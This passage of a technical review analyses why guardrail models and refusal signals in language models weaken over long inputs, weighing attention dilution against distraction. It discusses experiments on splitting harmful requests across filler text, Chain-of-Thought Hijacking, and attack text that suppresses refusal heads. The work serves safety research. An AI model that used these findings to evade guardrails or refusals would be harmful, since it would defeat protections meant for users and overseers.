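Fu and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests divided into pieces, placing the pieces in one of four regions of the book text: the start, the early middle, the late middle or the end. GPT-oss-120b's rate of unfulfilled requests changed little between regions, with almost no weakness in the middle. The researchers conclude that hard-to-find locations can't explain why the model fulfills harmful requests that it has to infer.

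The result covers only one model, and it may not conflict with the guardrail findings, because resistance to position effects may be a feature of that model's family. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, one of the two guardrails that resisted these effects, derives from GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family.

Placing the pieces in the middle could also have had two opposite effects that cancelled out, weakening harm detection but making the pieces harder to find. Placing harmless divided requests in the same four regions would show whether the model finds the pieces equally well in each.

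The distance between the pieces mattered more than which part of the text they were in. In a separate test at medium reasoning effort, Fu and colleagues put the pieces side by side, spread them over a quarter of the text, or scattered them throughout. The table shows the percentage of requests that GPT-oss-120b did not fulfill.

| Arrangement of the pieces | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
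|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 92 | 87 | 79 |
| Within a quarter of the text | 79 | 67 | 57 |
| Throughout the text | 77 | 69 | 58 |

At any given length, all three arrangements contain the same amount of filler, so dilution at the decision token can't explain the difference. When the pieces are adjacent, a nearby token may combine them before the filler intervenes, which would give the model an early representation of the whole aim. Even a small separation can remove the benefit. In a 1,000-token text, spreading the pieces over a quarter of the length, or 250 tokens, lowered the result by 14 points.

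Half of the attention layers in GPT-oss models cover only the latest 128 tokens, so only adjacent pieces can interact directly in those layers. However, GPT-oss-20b has the same design and gained almost nothing from adjacency, averaging 74% with adjacent pieces and 72% with scattered ones. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the benefit.

Hadeliya and colleagues moved the padding instead of the harmful text. They inserted random tokens either between the system prompt and the task, as if left over from earlier interactions, or after the task, as if the user had added more material. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both kept more of their ability to carry out harmful tasks when the padding came first. The researchers suggest that padding before the task keeps the task description close to the point where the agent starts to act, whereas padding after it makes the model attend across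 a gap that is rare in training.

This comparison uses scores on harmful tasks, so an agent with padding before the task may have scored higher because it refused less often or because it followed the instructions better. Better instruction-following seems more likely, given the losses on harmless tasks, but only refusal rates for both placements could confirm it. In real sessions, tool outputs come after the user's request, and padding placed there lowered performance more.

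### What position effects imply about dilution

Position effects rule out one simple account, in which a passage's relevance scores are the same everywhere and a single attention head connects it directly to the decision token, but dilution could still contribute. The two-layer calculation shows that dilution in earlier layers can favour text at the beginning of a prompt. It can't favour text at the end in the same way, so the advantage there must come from position encodings, training or formatting.

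Dilution can also magnify a position bias that stays constant. Suppose a 50-token harmful passage scores 5 above the filler at the edge of an input and 3 above it in the middle, at every length. With no attention sink, the softmax formula gives the following attention mass:

| Filler tokens | Passage at the edge | Passage in the middle | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97% | 83% | 14 |
| 2,000 | 79% | 33% | 45 |
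| 8,000 | 48% | 11% | 37 |
| 32,000 | 19% | 3% | 16 |

The gap widens and then narrows even though the bias in the scores stays constant, so a growing edge-middle gap doesn't prove that models become more biased with length. The gap in guardrail recall rises and falls in a similar way, but the resemblance is only suggestive. Attention mass doesn't translate directly into recall, and the narrowing at 32,768 words came largely from a drop in recall at the end of the prompt. A constant bias doesn't explain why recall fell so much faster there than at the start.

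Results for harmful passages at the end of the prompt provide some evidence of dilution. These passages are equally close to the decision token at every length, so distance can't reduce their recall. Yet guardrails caught only 55.5% of them at 16,384 words, compared with an average of 73% at 256 words across all positions, with prompts and replies combined. Dilution can explain a decline at the end, although unfamiliar input lengths could also contribute.

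### Varying length and position together

The relative positions in the guardrail benchmark change two quantities at once. When an input doubles in length, a passage halfway through has twice as much filler before it and twice as much after it. A better experiment would set these amounts independently, because the proposed causes predict different results:

- If dilution occurs only at the decision token, recall should depend on the total amount of filler, however it is divided.
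- If distance lowers the passage's scores, filler after the passage should do more damage.
- If dilution also weakens relays in earlier layers, filler before the passage should do more damage.

Each harmful passage would have to appear at every tested position, with the same filler in the same order and the instructions in the same place. All inputs should fit within the model's training length. Harmless passages in the same positions would show whether false alarms also change with position. Chat models would also need to be tested with harmless requests in those positions, to check whether they can still find and follow them.

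The experiment should also separate the effect of distance from the effect of contact with the formatting markers. In a long input, adding a few hundred words of filler between the passage and the nearest marker would barely change the passage's distance from the decision token. If this filler removed the advantage of placing the passage at the edges, that advantage would depend on contact with the markers or on being the very first or last text, and gradual effects of distance would be an unlikely cause.

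## Measurements of attention and refusal signals as context grows

Recall and refusal rates measure only the final step in the attention explanation. Testing the earlier steps requires measuring inside the model how much attention reaches the harmful passage and how strong the resulting harm signal is. Several studies have found that both decline as context grows, but the pattern doesn't always match dilution, and in some models the harm signal persists until the last few tokens before the answer.

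### Attention and verdict scores in guardrails

Chen and colleagues measured attention, harm signal and recall together in six guardrail models, using only unsafe inputs. They took the attention weights from the decision token and divided them among the harmful passage, the filler and everything else (the first token, the system prompt and the chat template). If head $h$ gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_{h,i}$, and the model has $M$ heads in all its layers together, the average attention mass on the passage $P$ is

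$$A_P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^{M}\sum_{i \in P}\alpha_{h,i}$$

The paper measures the harm signal by the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the tokens that mean "unsafe" minus the highest among those that mean "safe". When the margin is positive, the guardrail answers "unsafe".

As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention mass on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. Attention mass on the filler rose steadily, while the mass on everything else fell slightly in most models. The average margin shrank in all six models, and recall fell with it.

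The inputs made of repeated harmful text serve as a control. Attention to the harmful text was higher in the longest of these inputs than in the shortest. This is partly by construction, since the only other text is the template and system prompt, but it does show that the template and system prompt don't absorb more attention as inputs get longer. The margin didn't decline systematically either. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to weaken the harm signal in these six models, although hundreds of copies provide far more evidence of harm than one passage does.

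Attention, margin and recall all change with length, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, controlling for a linear effect of the logarithm of length, on 48 data points, one for each combination of model and length.

| Quantities compared | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
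| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures fit the proposed chain. If attention affected recall only through the margin, and the relationships were linear, the last partial correlation should be the product of the other two, 0.54. But the figures support the chain only weakly, because recall is roughly the share of inputs with a positive margin, so anything that lowered the margin would produce a similar pattern.

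Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't establish cause, since other variables could affect all three quantities. The model itself is one such variable. Controlling for length doesn't remove stable differences between models, because every model contributes the same eight lengths. A better-trained guardrail might attend more to harmful text and also recognize more of it, without the first causing the second. The 48 points also come from only six models, so the very small p-values (below 0.0001) overstate the certainty. A stronger test would compare inputs of equal length within one model and check whether margins are smaller when the model attends less to the passage.

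### The heads that attend most to harmful text

The average attention across all heads can fall sharply while the important heads stay the same. In LlamaGuard3-8B, the 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for about a third of all attention on it at 256 words. If every other head had stopped attending to the passage, the average would have fallen to about a third of its value with no change in these top heads.

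The top 5% of heads must have lost attention too, by a factor of roughly 2 to 6, because their share of the attention on the passage changed little while the total fell. They accounted for 28% to 52% of it at 256 words and 34% to 51% at 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues chose the top heads separately at each length, but report that the most attentive heads stayed in the same middle and late layers.

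They also ranked heads by selectivity, the attention per token in the passage divided by the attention per token in the filler, and kept the top 5% across all lengths. The table compares these heads in each guardrail with the equivalent heads in the general-purpose model its developers built it from. The attention figures are the average percentage of the selected heads' attention that goes to the passage at 32,768 words.

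| Guardrail | Attention to passage, original model | Attention to passage, guardrail | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 1.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 1.7 | 3.9 | 25.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 1.8 | 3.2 | 16.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 3.6 | 10.9 | 33.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 3.1 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

After safety training, these heads gave roughly two to five times as much attention to harmful text. Guardrails that attend more to this text also tend to have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.73. LlamaGuard3-8B is an exception, with the lowest recall of the six guardrails despite a fairly high attention share. All of these figures come from inputs of the same length, so differences between models can produce such a correlation even when length is controlled.

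The attention shares in the table also show roughly how selective these heads are. If the passage is 100 words long and all the remaining attention goes to the filler, each token in the passage gets 11 to 56 times as much attention as a filler token. That corresponds to a softmax score advantage of 2.4 to 4.0. The true advantage is larger, because some of the remaining attention goes to sinks. A passage would need an advantage of at least 5.8 to get half of a head's attention at this length. These heads clearly favour harmful text, but not by enough to keep most of their attention on it in a very long input.

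### Dilution or distraction in guardrails

If dilution is the cause, each head's selectivity should stay constant as filler accumulates. Chen and colleagues report that selectivity in the selected heads stays far above 1 at every length. This is a weaker result, because a ratio that fell from 200 to 20 would also stay far above 1. They also chose these heads for ranking high at every length, which further weakens the evidence for constant selectivity. The heads still attend disproportionately to the harmful passage, but possibly much less so than at shorter lengths.

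The fixed-ratio test gives a less clear result. It compares attention on two stretches of text that stay the same while filler grows, here the harmful passage and the template. If dilution were the only cause, both should lose attention by the same factor within any one head. But average attention on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention on the template and other fixed text barely fell.

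This may mean that relevance scores shifted, which would be distraction, but the figures are averages. Averaging heads that have strong sinks with heads that don't can produce the same pattern even if no score changes.

The guardrail results fit dilution better than distraction. The filler gained the attention that the passage lost, the same regions of the model kept attending to harmful text, and the margin held steady when there was no filler. Selectivity values for individual heads at each context length would show how much the scores also shifted.

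### Refusal signals during long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and these tokens also compete for attention with the user's request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects refusal and presents an attack that makes a model reason at length about a harmless puzzle before it answers a harmful request.

In a pilot study, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning.

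These differences are too large to be chance, but length may not be the cause. In the third condition, the prompt's wording changed along with the length, and asking for thorough step-by-step work could itself encourage compliance. The first condition removed nearly all of the model's reasoning, and with it the chance to work out an answer. The reasoning in this pilot was also about the harmful request, so unlike ordinary filler, it may have repeated the harmful words. Not all models show the same trend. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made GPT-oss-120b safer.

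The main experiment, on Qwen3-14B, controlled length better. Zhao and colleagues first found a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing this direction raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. They then had the model solve a puzzle and recorded reasoning of up to 47,000 tokens. They cut text from the middle of this reasoning to make versions of six lengths, starting at 1,000 tokens. They measured the refusal component, the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction, at the last token of each version.

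The refusal component stayed near zero until about layer 15 of the model's 40. In late layers, it was lower after longer reasoning whenever the prompt contained a harmful instruction. It changed little with harmless instructions, so the decline isn't just a general drift in activations over long inputs. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker form of this trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This experiment is close to a direct test of whether added text weakens the refusal signal. The prompt and the end of the reasoning are the same at every length. Tokens attend only backward, so the reasoning cannot change what Qwen3-14B computed from the prompt. Any information about harm in those computations was still present, unchanged, after 47,000 tokens. The decline must therefore come from later tokens retrieving less of that information.

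The timing of the measurement is a weakness because the recorded text stops at the end of the puzzle, before the model starts to reason about the harmful request. The refusal signal may be weak at that point because the model is still working on the puzzle, and it could recover once the model turns to the request. Measuring the signal again just before the answer would show whether it does.

### The ratio of harmful words to puzzle words

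Zhao and colleagues also measured the ratio of each attention head's attention on the harmful words to its attention on the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000, with the clearest decline in the middle and late layers.

The paper presents the decline as evidence that long reasoning dilutes the refusal signal. But both stretches of text are fixed, so dilution would reduce attention to each by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. The decline must come from distraction, a shift of $\ln(0.190/0.158)$, or about 0.18, in the relevance scores relative to each other. The paper calculates the ratio separately for each head before averaging, so the averaging wouldn't create a false decline.

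The keys of the prompt tokens can't have changed either, for the same reason as the rest of the prompt's activations. So the shift must come from the query vector at the token where attention was measured, or from how position encoding treats greater distances. The query might have moved toward the puzzle because the model had spent longer working on it. Dilution in earlier layers could also have changed the query, as it apparently did in the retrieval model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained.

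The measured distraction is small compared with the possible dilution. The ratio fell by 17% as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but dilution over that range could cut the attention mass on the harmful words to about a quarter. The ratio would not reflect any of that loss. It also can't explain what happened in the longest versions, because the refusal measurements extend to 47,000 tokens. Reporting the attention mass on the harmful words alongside the ratio would show how much of the total loss was dilution.

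Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, measured total attention to the input and found that it shrank as reasoning grew longer, which they call attention dilution. Some decline is almost inevitable as tokens accumulate, though. They also attribute part of the decline to position encodings, but that part isn't dilution in the strict sense, because position encodings change the attention scores themselves.

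Their refusal results suggest that losing some attention often doesn't weaken refusal. With reasoning limited to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.6 refused 99.6% to 99.8% of 520 plainly worded harmful requests. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B, GLM4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 refused all of them. Qwen3-8B's refusals fell more on disguised requests, by 6 to 35 points depending on the disguise. This would make sense if a plain request produces a harm signal well above the threshold for refusal, while a disguised one starts closer to it. But 4,096 tokens was an upper limit, and the models may have needed very little reasoning to refuse a plain request.

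### Attention lost without added length

Attention can also shift away from harmful words when the input doesn't get longer. Hu and colleagues found this distraction in Gemma2-9B-It while an automated attack kept rewriting 60 added tokens, and it also occurred in three other chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers also took finished prompts from three kinds of attack and replaced varying amounts of the added text, from none to all, with the letter "x". The more of the original wording they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the model complied. Replacing words with placeholders changes the content much more than the length, so this result also points to distraction rather than length.

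Only one of the three attacks is normally a long-context attack. It fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model can also learn from these examples. Because of memory limits, Hu and colleagues used no more than eight examples, far fewer than such prompts can hold. Their measurements therefore show that the wording around a request can draw attention away from it, but they provide little evidence about ordinary long documents, which aren't worded to defeat a model's safeguards.

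Giving a model tools can weaken the refusal signal too. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested the same harmful requests with and without tools in five models. The refusal component was significantly lower with tools in the Qwen, Mistral, Command-R and Gemma models, but not in the Llama model. In all five, a lower component predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well. An unsafe case had a lower component than a safe one with a probability of 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.5 by chance.

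This fits the increase in refusal failures that Takehi and colleagues found when they gave models tools. Enabling tools both adds text and changes the task, so it's unclear which caused the increase. *Behavior Beyond Text* also concludes that the refusal component explains only part of the unsafe behaviour.

### Harm signals that last until the answer

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The refusal signal's time course differed from the steady decline that would be expected if dilution weakened the signal as reasoning accumulated.

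In reasoning models with poor safety, the predicted probability of refusal rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed template that closes the reasoning. In models with better safety, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, it dropped little or not at all, and in some cases it rose at the end.

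Dilution alone doesn't explain this drop well. The request's share of the input shrinks throughout the reasoning, yet the refusal signal grows and then holds steady. By the end, much of the reasoning seems to carry the signal, so even a head that spread its attention evenly over the text should pick it up. The drop seems to fit the rival explanation better, in which the model recognizes harm but something downstream overrides that recognition. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to a small set of heads that counteract refusal.

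One of their results is consistent with length playing a role. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer directly, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. The closing tokens are the same for every request, so information about the request can reach them only through attention, and a longer text could make that harder. But cutting the reasoning also removes whatever the model had written in favour of complying.

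The probe may also have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal replies came from ordinary conversations. If so, a plateau would show only that the model was still reasoning about a harmful subject. However, this interpretation doesn't explain why the final drop occurs mainly in poorly aligned models.

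The results of Yin and colleagues don't necessarily contradict the gradual decline in Qwen3-14B. That model was reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, which acts as filler. The models with the sharp drop were reasoning about the harmful request itself, so each sentence could renew the harm signal. Applying the same probe to both kinds of reasoning in one model would test this explanation.

Accumulated context in a conversation can also strengthen the signal of harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three open models in conversations that gradually worked toward a harmful goal and were designed to end in compliance. The models' activations separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones, and removing the earlier turns generally made the separation worse. However, the later turns were probably more explicit,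 and the earlier ones were part of the harmful plan, so the study doesn't test the effect of harmless filler.

A small amount of harmless context has little effect on the refusal signal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more constructive, detects harmful prompts from the refusal signal at the final token. Its detector flagged 93.0% of harmful prompts when they stood alone and 89.5% when they followed one harmless question and answer on a related topic. This is consistent with slight dilution, but the context is far too short to show how the signal behaves over thousands of tokens.

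### The limits of attention weights as evidence

Most of these studies average attention over many heads. The per-head figures for guardrails show that the decline also occurs in the heads that attend most to harmful text, but those heads don't necessarily determine the verdict. A head can attend to a harmful passage because its style or format stands out from an encyclopedia article. To identify harm-detection heads, researchers would also need harmless passages that stand out equally, similar to the matched pairs of prompts that Chu and colleagues used.

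An attention weight also doesn't measure how much a token contributes to a head's output, because that depends on the token's value vector as well. Two heads that each place 5% of their attention on a passage can have very different effects on refusal. Multiplying each weight by the token's value vector, and projecting the result onto the refusal direction or the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, would come closer to measuring the harm signal the passage provides.

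Measuring at only one token can miss a signal that is present at another. Husieva and Alvarez looked for harmfulness at the last token of the user's message and for a signal related to refusal at the marker that ends the turn. The directions for the two signals were only weakly aligned. Researchers who measured refusal at the end marker could find a weak signal and conclude that the model hadn't recognized the harm, although the evidence was available a token or two earlier. Measurements at the end of a puzzle have the same problem, because the model has not yet reached the point where it decides.

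Information about the harmful passage can also reach the decision token indirectly, through intermediate tokens or through a reasoning model's own restatement of the request. Direct attention to the passage could then fall to almost zero without weakening the refusal.

Direct attention from the decision token may also stay high while filler before the passage weakens a relay in an earlier layer. Measuring attention at the intermediate tokens would help, but the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of layers. Researchers can avoid tracing every route by changing the attention inside the model and observing whether the verdict changes.

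## Interventions on attention and on individual heads

Measurements alone can't show whether lost attention causes missed harm. Interventions, which change one part of a model and leave the rest alone, can answer three questions:

1. Does a head carry the harm signal? If so, deleting its output, or replacing it with the output from a harmless prompt, should weaken refusal.
2. Does the loss of attention cause the failure? If so, lowering attention to the harmful passage in a short input, to the level found in long ones, should make the model miss the harm.
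3. Does restoring attention undo the failure? If so, raising attention in a long input to its short-input level should bring detection back.

A positive answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A head can carry the harm signal but lose too little attention to weaken harm recognition. Raising attention can also help when lost attention didn't cause the failure, because a stronger harm signal could compensate for a guardrail's higher threshold for flagging harm.

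### Hiding the filler from guardrail models

Chen and colleagues intervened on six guardrail models, using unsafe inputs of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 words. In their first test, they restricted which text the models could attend to. The guardrails labelled 47.8% of the inputs unsafe with everything visible, and 70.2% with only the harmful passage and the chat template visible. When an equal number of filler tokens took the passage's place, they labelled 24.0% unsafe.

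The passage therefore still provides enough evidence for an "unsafe" verdict in many cases where the guardrail misses it. Shortening the input by removing the harmful passage doesn't produce the same improvement. But hiding the filler removes its competition for attention, its content and almost all of the input's length at once. The filler-only condition can't separate these effects because it is as short as the passage-only condition. The result fits dilution, distraction and a general weakness on long inputs equally well.

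The 24.0% is surprisingly high, because Chen and colleagues had screened the filler for harm and the same six models wrongly flag only about 15% of safe texts in the 256-word benchmark inputs. Some of the 24.0% could come from harmful user questions that remained visible when the guardrail judged a reply. Masking may also produce odd-looking fragments that make guardrails more likely to answer "unsafe". In that case, part of the rise to 70.2% would come from the oddness of the inputs rather than better recognition of harm. Masking safe passages in the same way would show whether this happens, but the test used only unsafe ones.

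Masking could also have lowered recall if the visible tokens kept their original position numbers, because gaps between them lowered recall in Liu's retrieval tests. The same six guardrails caught 78.6% of unsafe texts in the 256-word benchmark inputs, so they did worse with all of the filler hidden than with a small amount of it visible.

The 47.8% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the main benchmark, where the six models' recall averaged 53% at 4,096 words, 40% at 16,384 and 29% at 32,768, or about 40% across the three lengths in the masking test. Chen and colleagues may have used an easier subset of texts or a different rule for reading the verdict. The comparison within the masking test is still informative, but its figures shouldn't be combined with the benchmark's.

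### Amplifying attention to the harmful passage

The second test comes closer to the attention explanation because it leaves the filler in place. Chen and colleagues took the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage and multiplied the decision token's attention weights on the passage by 2, 4 or 8. They then rescaled each head's weights to sum to 1 again. If a head originally gives the passage a share $A$ of its attention, multiplying by $m$ changes the share to

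$$A' = \frac{mA}{1 + (m-1)A}$$

With $m = 8$, a share of 10% becomes 47%. This is equivalent to adding $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, to each of the passage's relevance scores.

| Multiplier | Change in recall, selected heads | Change in recall, equal number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points | Between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 4 | +3.8 points | Between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 8 | +6.4 points | Between −0.3 and −0.1 |

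Recall rose in all six guardrails with each increase in the multiplier. This is the most direct evidence that attention to the harmful passage affects the verdict in long inputs, because the input text did not change.

The random heads are a weaker control than they appear. Most heads give the passage very little attention, and 0.1% multiplied by eight is still less than 1%. Amplification therefore changed attention much more in the selected heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which heads were chosen. A stricter control would use the selected heads to amplify attention to filler of the same length or to a harmless passage. Using a harmless passage would also test whether amplification causes false alarms.

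Even the largest gain, 6.4 points, is less than a third of the 22.5 points that Chen and colleagues report for masking. The size of the multiplier probably isn't the main reason for this gap. At 32,768 words, the selected heads gave the passage between 3% and 15% of their attention on average, depending on the model. An eightfold multiplier raises these averages to at most 21% and 58%, a four- to sixfold increase. As inputs grew from 256 words, attention to the passage had fallen by a factor of about 2 to 6 in the heads that attended to it most, so the multiplier should have returned direct attention roughly to its short-input level. However, the gain hadn't levelled off, so a larger multiplier might have increased it.

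There are several other possible reasons for the gap:

- The other 95% of heads still lost attention to the filler. Some of them may matter for the verdict even though they favour the passage less strongly.
- The intervention changed attention only from the decision token. If filler had weakened a relay through intermediate tokens, amplifying the last step couldn't recover what the relay had lost.
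- Filler placed before the passage can alter how the model represents the passage itself. Masking removes this influence, but amplification only increases the weight on the altered representation.
- Masking also removes the effects of unfamiliar length and any tendency of harmless filler to push the verdict toward "safe".

The first three reasons are compatible with dilution, but only in a broader sense than a few heads attending less to the passage at the decision token. The last includes causes unrelated to attention share. An intermediate test could separate some of these reasons by blocking the decision token's attention to filler in every head, while leaving attention between all other positions unchanged. If recall rose by nearly as much as it did with full masking, that would mean the loss occurs mainly at the decision token. A small rise would suggest that the loss comes from earlier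 steps or from length.

Chen and colleagues didn't run the reverse experiment, which would answer the second question. They could have taken 256-word inputs that the guardrails labelled correctly and reduced attention to the harmful passage by the factor measured in long inputs. If the guardrails still caught the harm, attention loss in the selected heads would not be enough to explain the failures.

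### Where the selected heads come from

To select these heads, Chen and colleagues ranked them at each of the eight input lengths by their selectivity for the passage over the filler. They then combined the ranks into a stability score. If head $h$ has rank $r_L(h)$ at length $L$, and the model has $M$ heads, the score is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{L}\left(1 - \frac{r_L(h)}{M}\right)$$

A head that ranks near the top at every length scores close to 1. In most of the guardrails, the top 5% of heads lay between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. Because this procedure uses only attention, it can miss influential heads whose attention is less selective. Ranking heads by how much amplifying each one changes the logit margin would be slower but more relevant.

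Guardrail training seems mainly to strengthen heads that already pick out unusual passages. Chen and colleagues ranked heads by their attention to the passage and found similar rankings in each guardrail and its original general-purpose model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,768 words. The models differed more in how well attention stayed concentrated in the top heads as the input grew. In LlamaGuard3-8B, the top 5% of heads accounted for 34% of all attention on the passage at both the shortest and longest lengths, while in the original model their share fell from 29% to 20%. Across the six pairs, the top heads' share at the longest length was 8 to 20 percentage points higher in the guardrail than in the original model.

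The evidence that training reuses the same heads is weaker for two of the six guardrails, LlamaGuard3-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. A correlation over all heads mostly reflects the many heads that give the passage little attention, but Chen and colleagues also report an overlap score, apparently for the sets of top heads. If the two sets are equal in size, these scores mean that LlamaGuard3-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B share only about a fifth of their top heads with the original models, while the other four guardrails share between half and two thirds. Two random sets of this size would share about 5%, so even the lower figures show some continuity.

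In five of the six pairs, the guardrail's heads also lost attention faster with each doubling of length than the original model's heads. The exception was NemotronGuardV3-8B, whose heads lost attention at about three quarters of the original model's rate. A head that starts with more attention on the passage can lose more of it, so the faster loss doesn't mean that training made the heads more fragile.

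### Whether detection heads drive refusal in chat models

Chu and colleagues deleted up to 5% of the attention heads in six chat models, starting with those that responded most strongly to harmful words. This steadily weakened the refusal heads' push toward refusal, even though the refusal heads were left intact. Deleting the same number of random heads had little effect. Deleting up to 3% of neurons, chosen for their contribution to the refusal direction, weakened the refusal heads even more. The signal that reaches the refusal heads therefore passes through MLPs as well as attention heads.

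Deletion can't show whether detection heads supply information about harm or merely keep later computation working normally. Chu and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They swapped the detection heads' outputs between matched harmful and neutral prompts and left everything upstream unchanged.

In five of the six models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution, and putting the harmful output into the neutral run produced 39% to 71% of it. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, which suggests that its harm signal takes other routes or is spread over more heads.

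These results confirm that detection heads carry part of the harm signal in most of the models, but even replacing their output entirely left at least 65% of the difference intact. Partial dilution in the same heads should do less damage, but filler competes for attention in all of a model's full-attention heads, so it could weaken the other routes too. Chu and colleagues tested only short prompts, so their experiment didn't measure how much of the signal those routes would preserve in a long input.

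Strengthening detection heads can improve refusal even when attention to the harmful words is low. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3% of these heads and tested the models on harmful requests with text added by an automated attack. The average share of safe replies rose from 42% to 66%, though the gain ranged from 2 points in Guanaco to 39 in Mistral. Attack text optimized for one set of weights can stop working when the weights change for any reason, which could account for some of the improvement. However, safety also improved when they strengthened several parts of the refusal circuit and then generated new attacks against the modified models. These experiments support the claim that a stronger harm signal helps, but they do not show that dilution had weakened the signal.

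Zhao and colleagues selected the heads in layers 15 to 35 of Qwen3-14B whose attention shifted most clearly from the harmful words to the puzzle as the model's reasoning grew longer. Deleting these heads lowered the refusal component more than deleting random heads did. Deleting the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than deleting those in later layers.

The deletion experiment shows that some heads affected by long reasoning also contribute to the refusal signal, but not that their lost attention explains the weaker signal. Deleting a head removes its entire output, while the measured attention to the harmful words relative to the puzzle fell by only 17%. Deletion could therefore have a large effect even if the partial loss has almost none. Zhao and colleagues also measured the refusal component rather than the model's replies, so the deletion may not have changed whether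 the model refused.

The larger effect of deleting earlier heads is weak evidence that dilution begins early, because more layers depend on an early head and deleting it may have a larger effect regardless of how long the reasoning is. The paper also reports the number of selected heads inconsistently, as 60 in the text and 6 in the figure captions. A better test would restore the attention each head pays to the harmful words after short reasoning, then check whether the model refuses again.

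### Recognition that survives a failed refusal

A model can stop refusing while many of its harm-related attention heads remain active. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) took harmful requests that Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B refused and compared them with disguised versions that the models fulfilled. They estimated how much each head's output at the end of the instruction contributed to the refusal direction in a middle layer. They then selected the heads that clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests and grouped them by how they responded to successful attacks.

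| Response to a successful attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to refusal fell | 21 heads | 20 heads | Mostly layers 0 to 3 |
| Contribution changed little | 80 heads | 43 heads | Not specified |
| Contribution rose | 17 heads | 19 heads | Mostly layers 5 to 12 |

At least three quarters of the selected heads in each model therefore kept or increased their contribution, even though the attack succeeded. These counts depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.4 would put 7 heads of Llama-3-8B in the first group instead of 21, and a cutoff of 0.6 would put 45 there. The examples are also unusual, because only 2% to 3% of about 10,000 attempts produced a pair in which the original request failed and the disguised one succeeded.

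To test whether the suppressed heads mattered, Yin, Han and Li pushed the heads' output away from refusal on ordinary harmful requests. Changing eight heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of requests and Llama-2-7B with 82%. When they changed about 20 random heads instead, the models complied with only 4% and 10%, respectively. A failure in a few early heads can therefore disable refusal while most of the other harm-related heads still work. Yin, Han and Li don't claim that all successful attacks work this way.

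This intervention doesn't closely imitate dilution. Pushing a head's output in the opposite direction can make the head push against refusal, whereas neutral filler should only move the output toward what it would be for harmless text. The suppression in real attacks also has a different source than dilution. Yin, Han and Li traced each head's contribution back to individual tokens and found that the added attack text pushed strongly against refusal in the suppressed heads. Under simple dilution, the harmful words would contribute less and the added text would have little effect in either direction.

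How much recognition survives is less certain. Under attack, average activation along the refusal-related directions in the middle layers was 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B, and 72% in Llama-3-8B. This measure ignores sign, so it counts activity against refusal the same as activity for it. Deleting the heads that had become more active under attack reduced the remaining activation by only 18% and 14% respectively, so other components must have sustained most of it.

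Some of the surviving activity may also be a response to the attack rather than to the harmful request. In the heads that became more active, most of the increase came from the added attack text, and the harmful words contributed little. The added text may carry information copied from the request, but these heads could also have learned to respond to suspicious wording. Ordinary filler in a long document wouldn't trigger that response.

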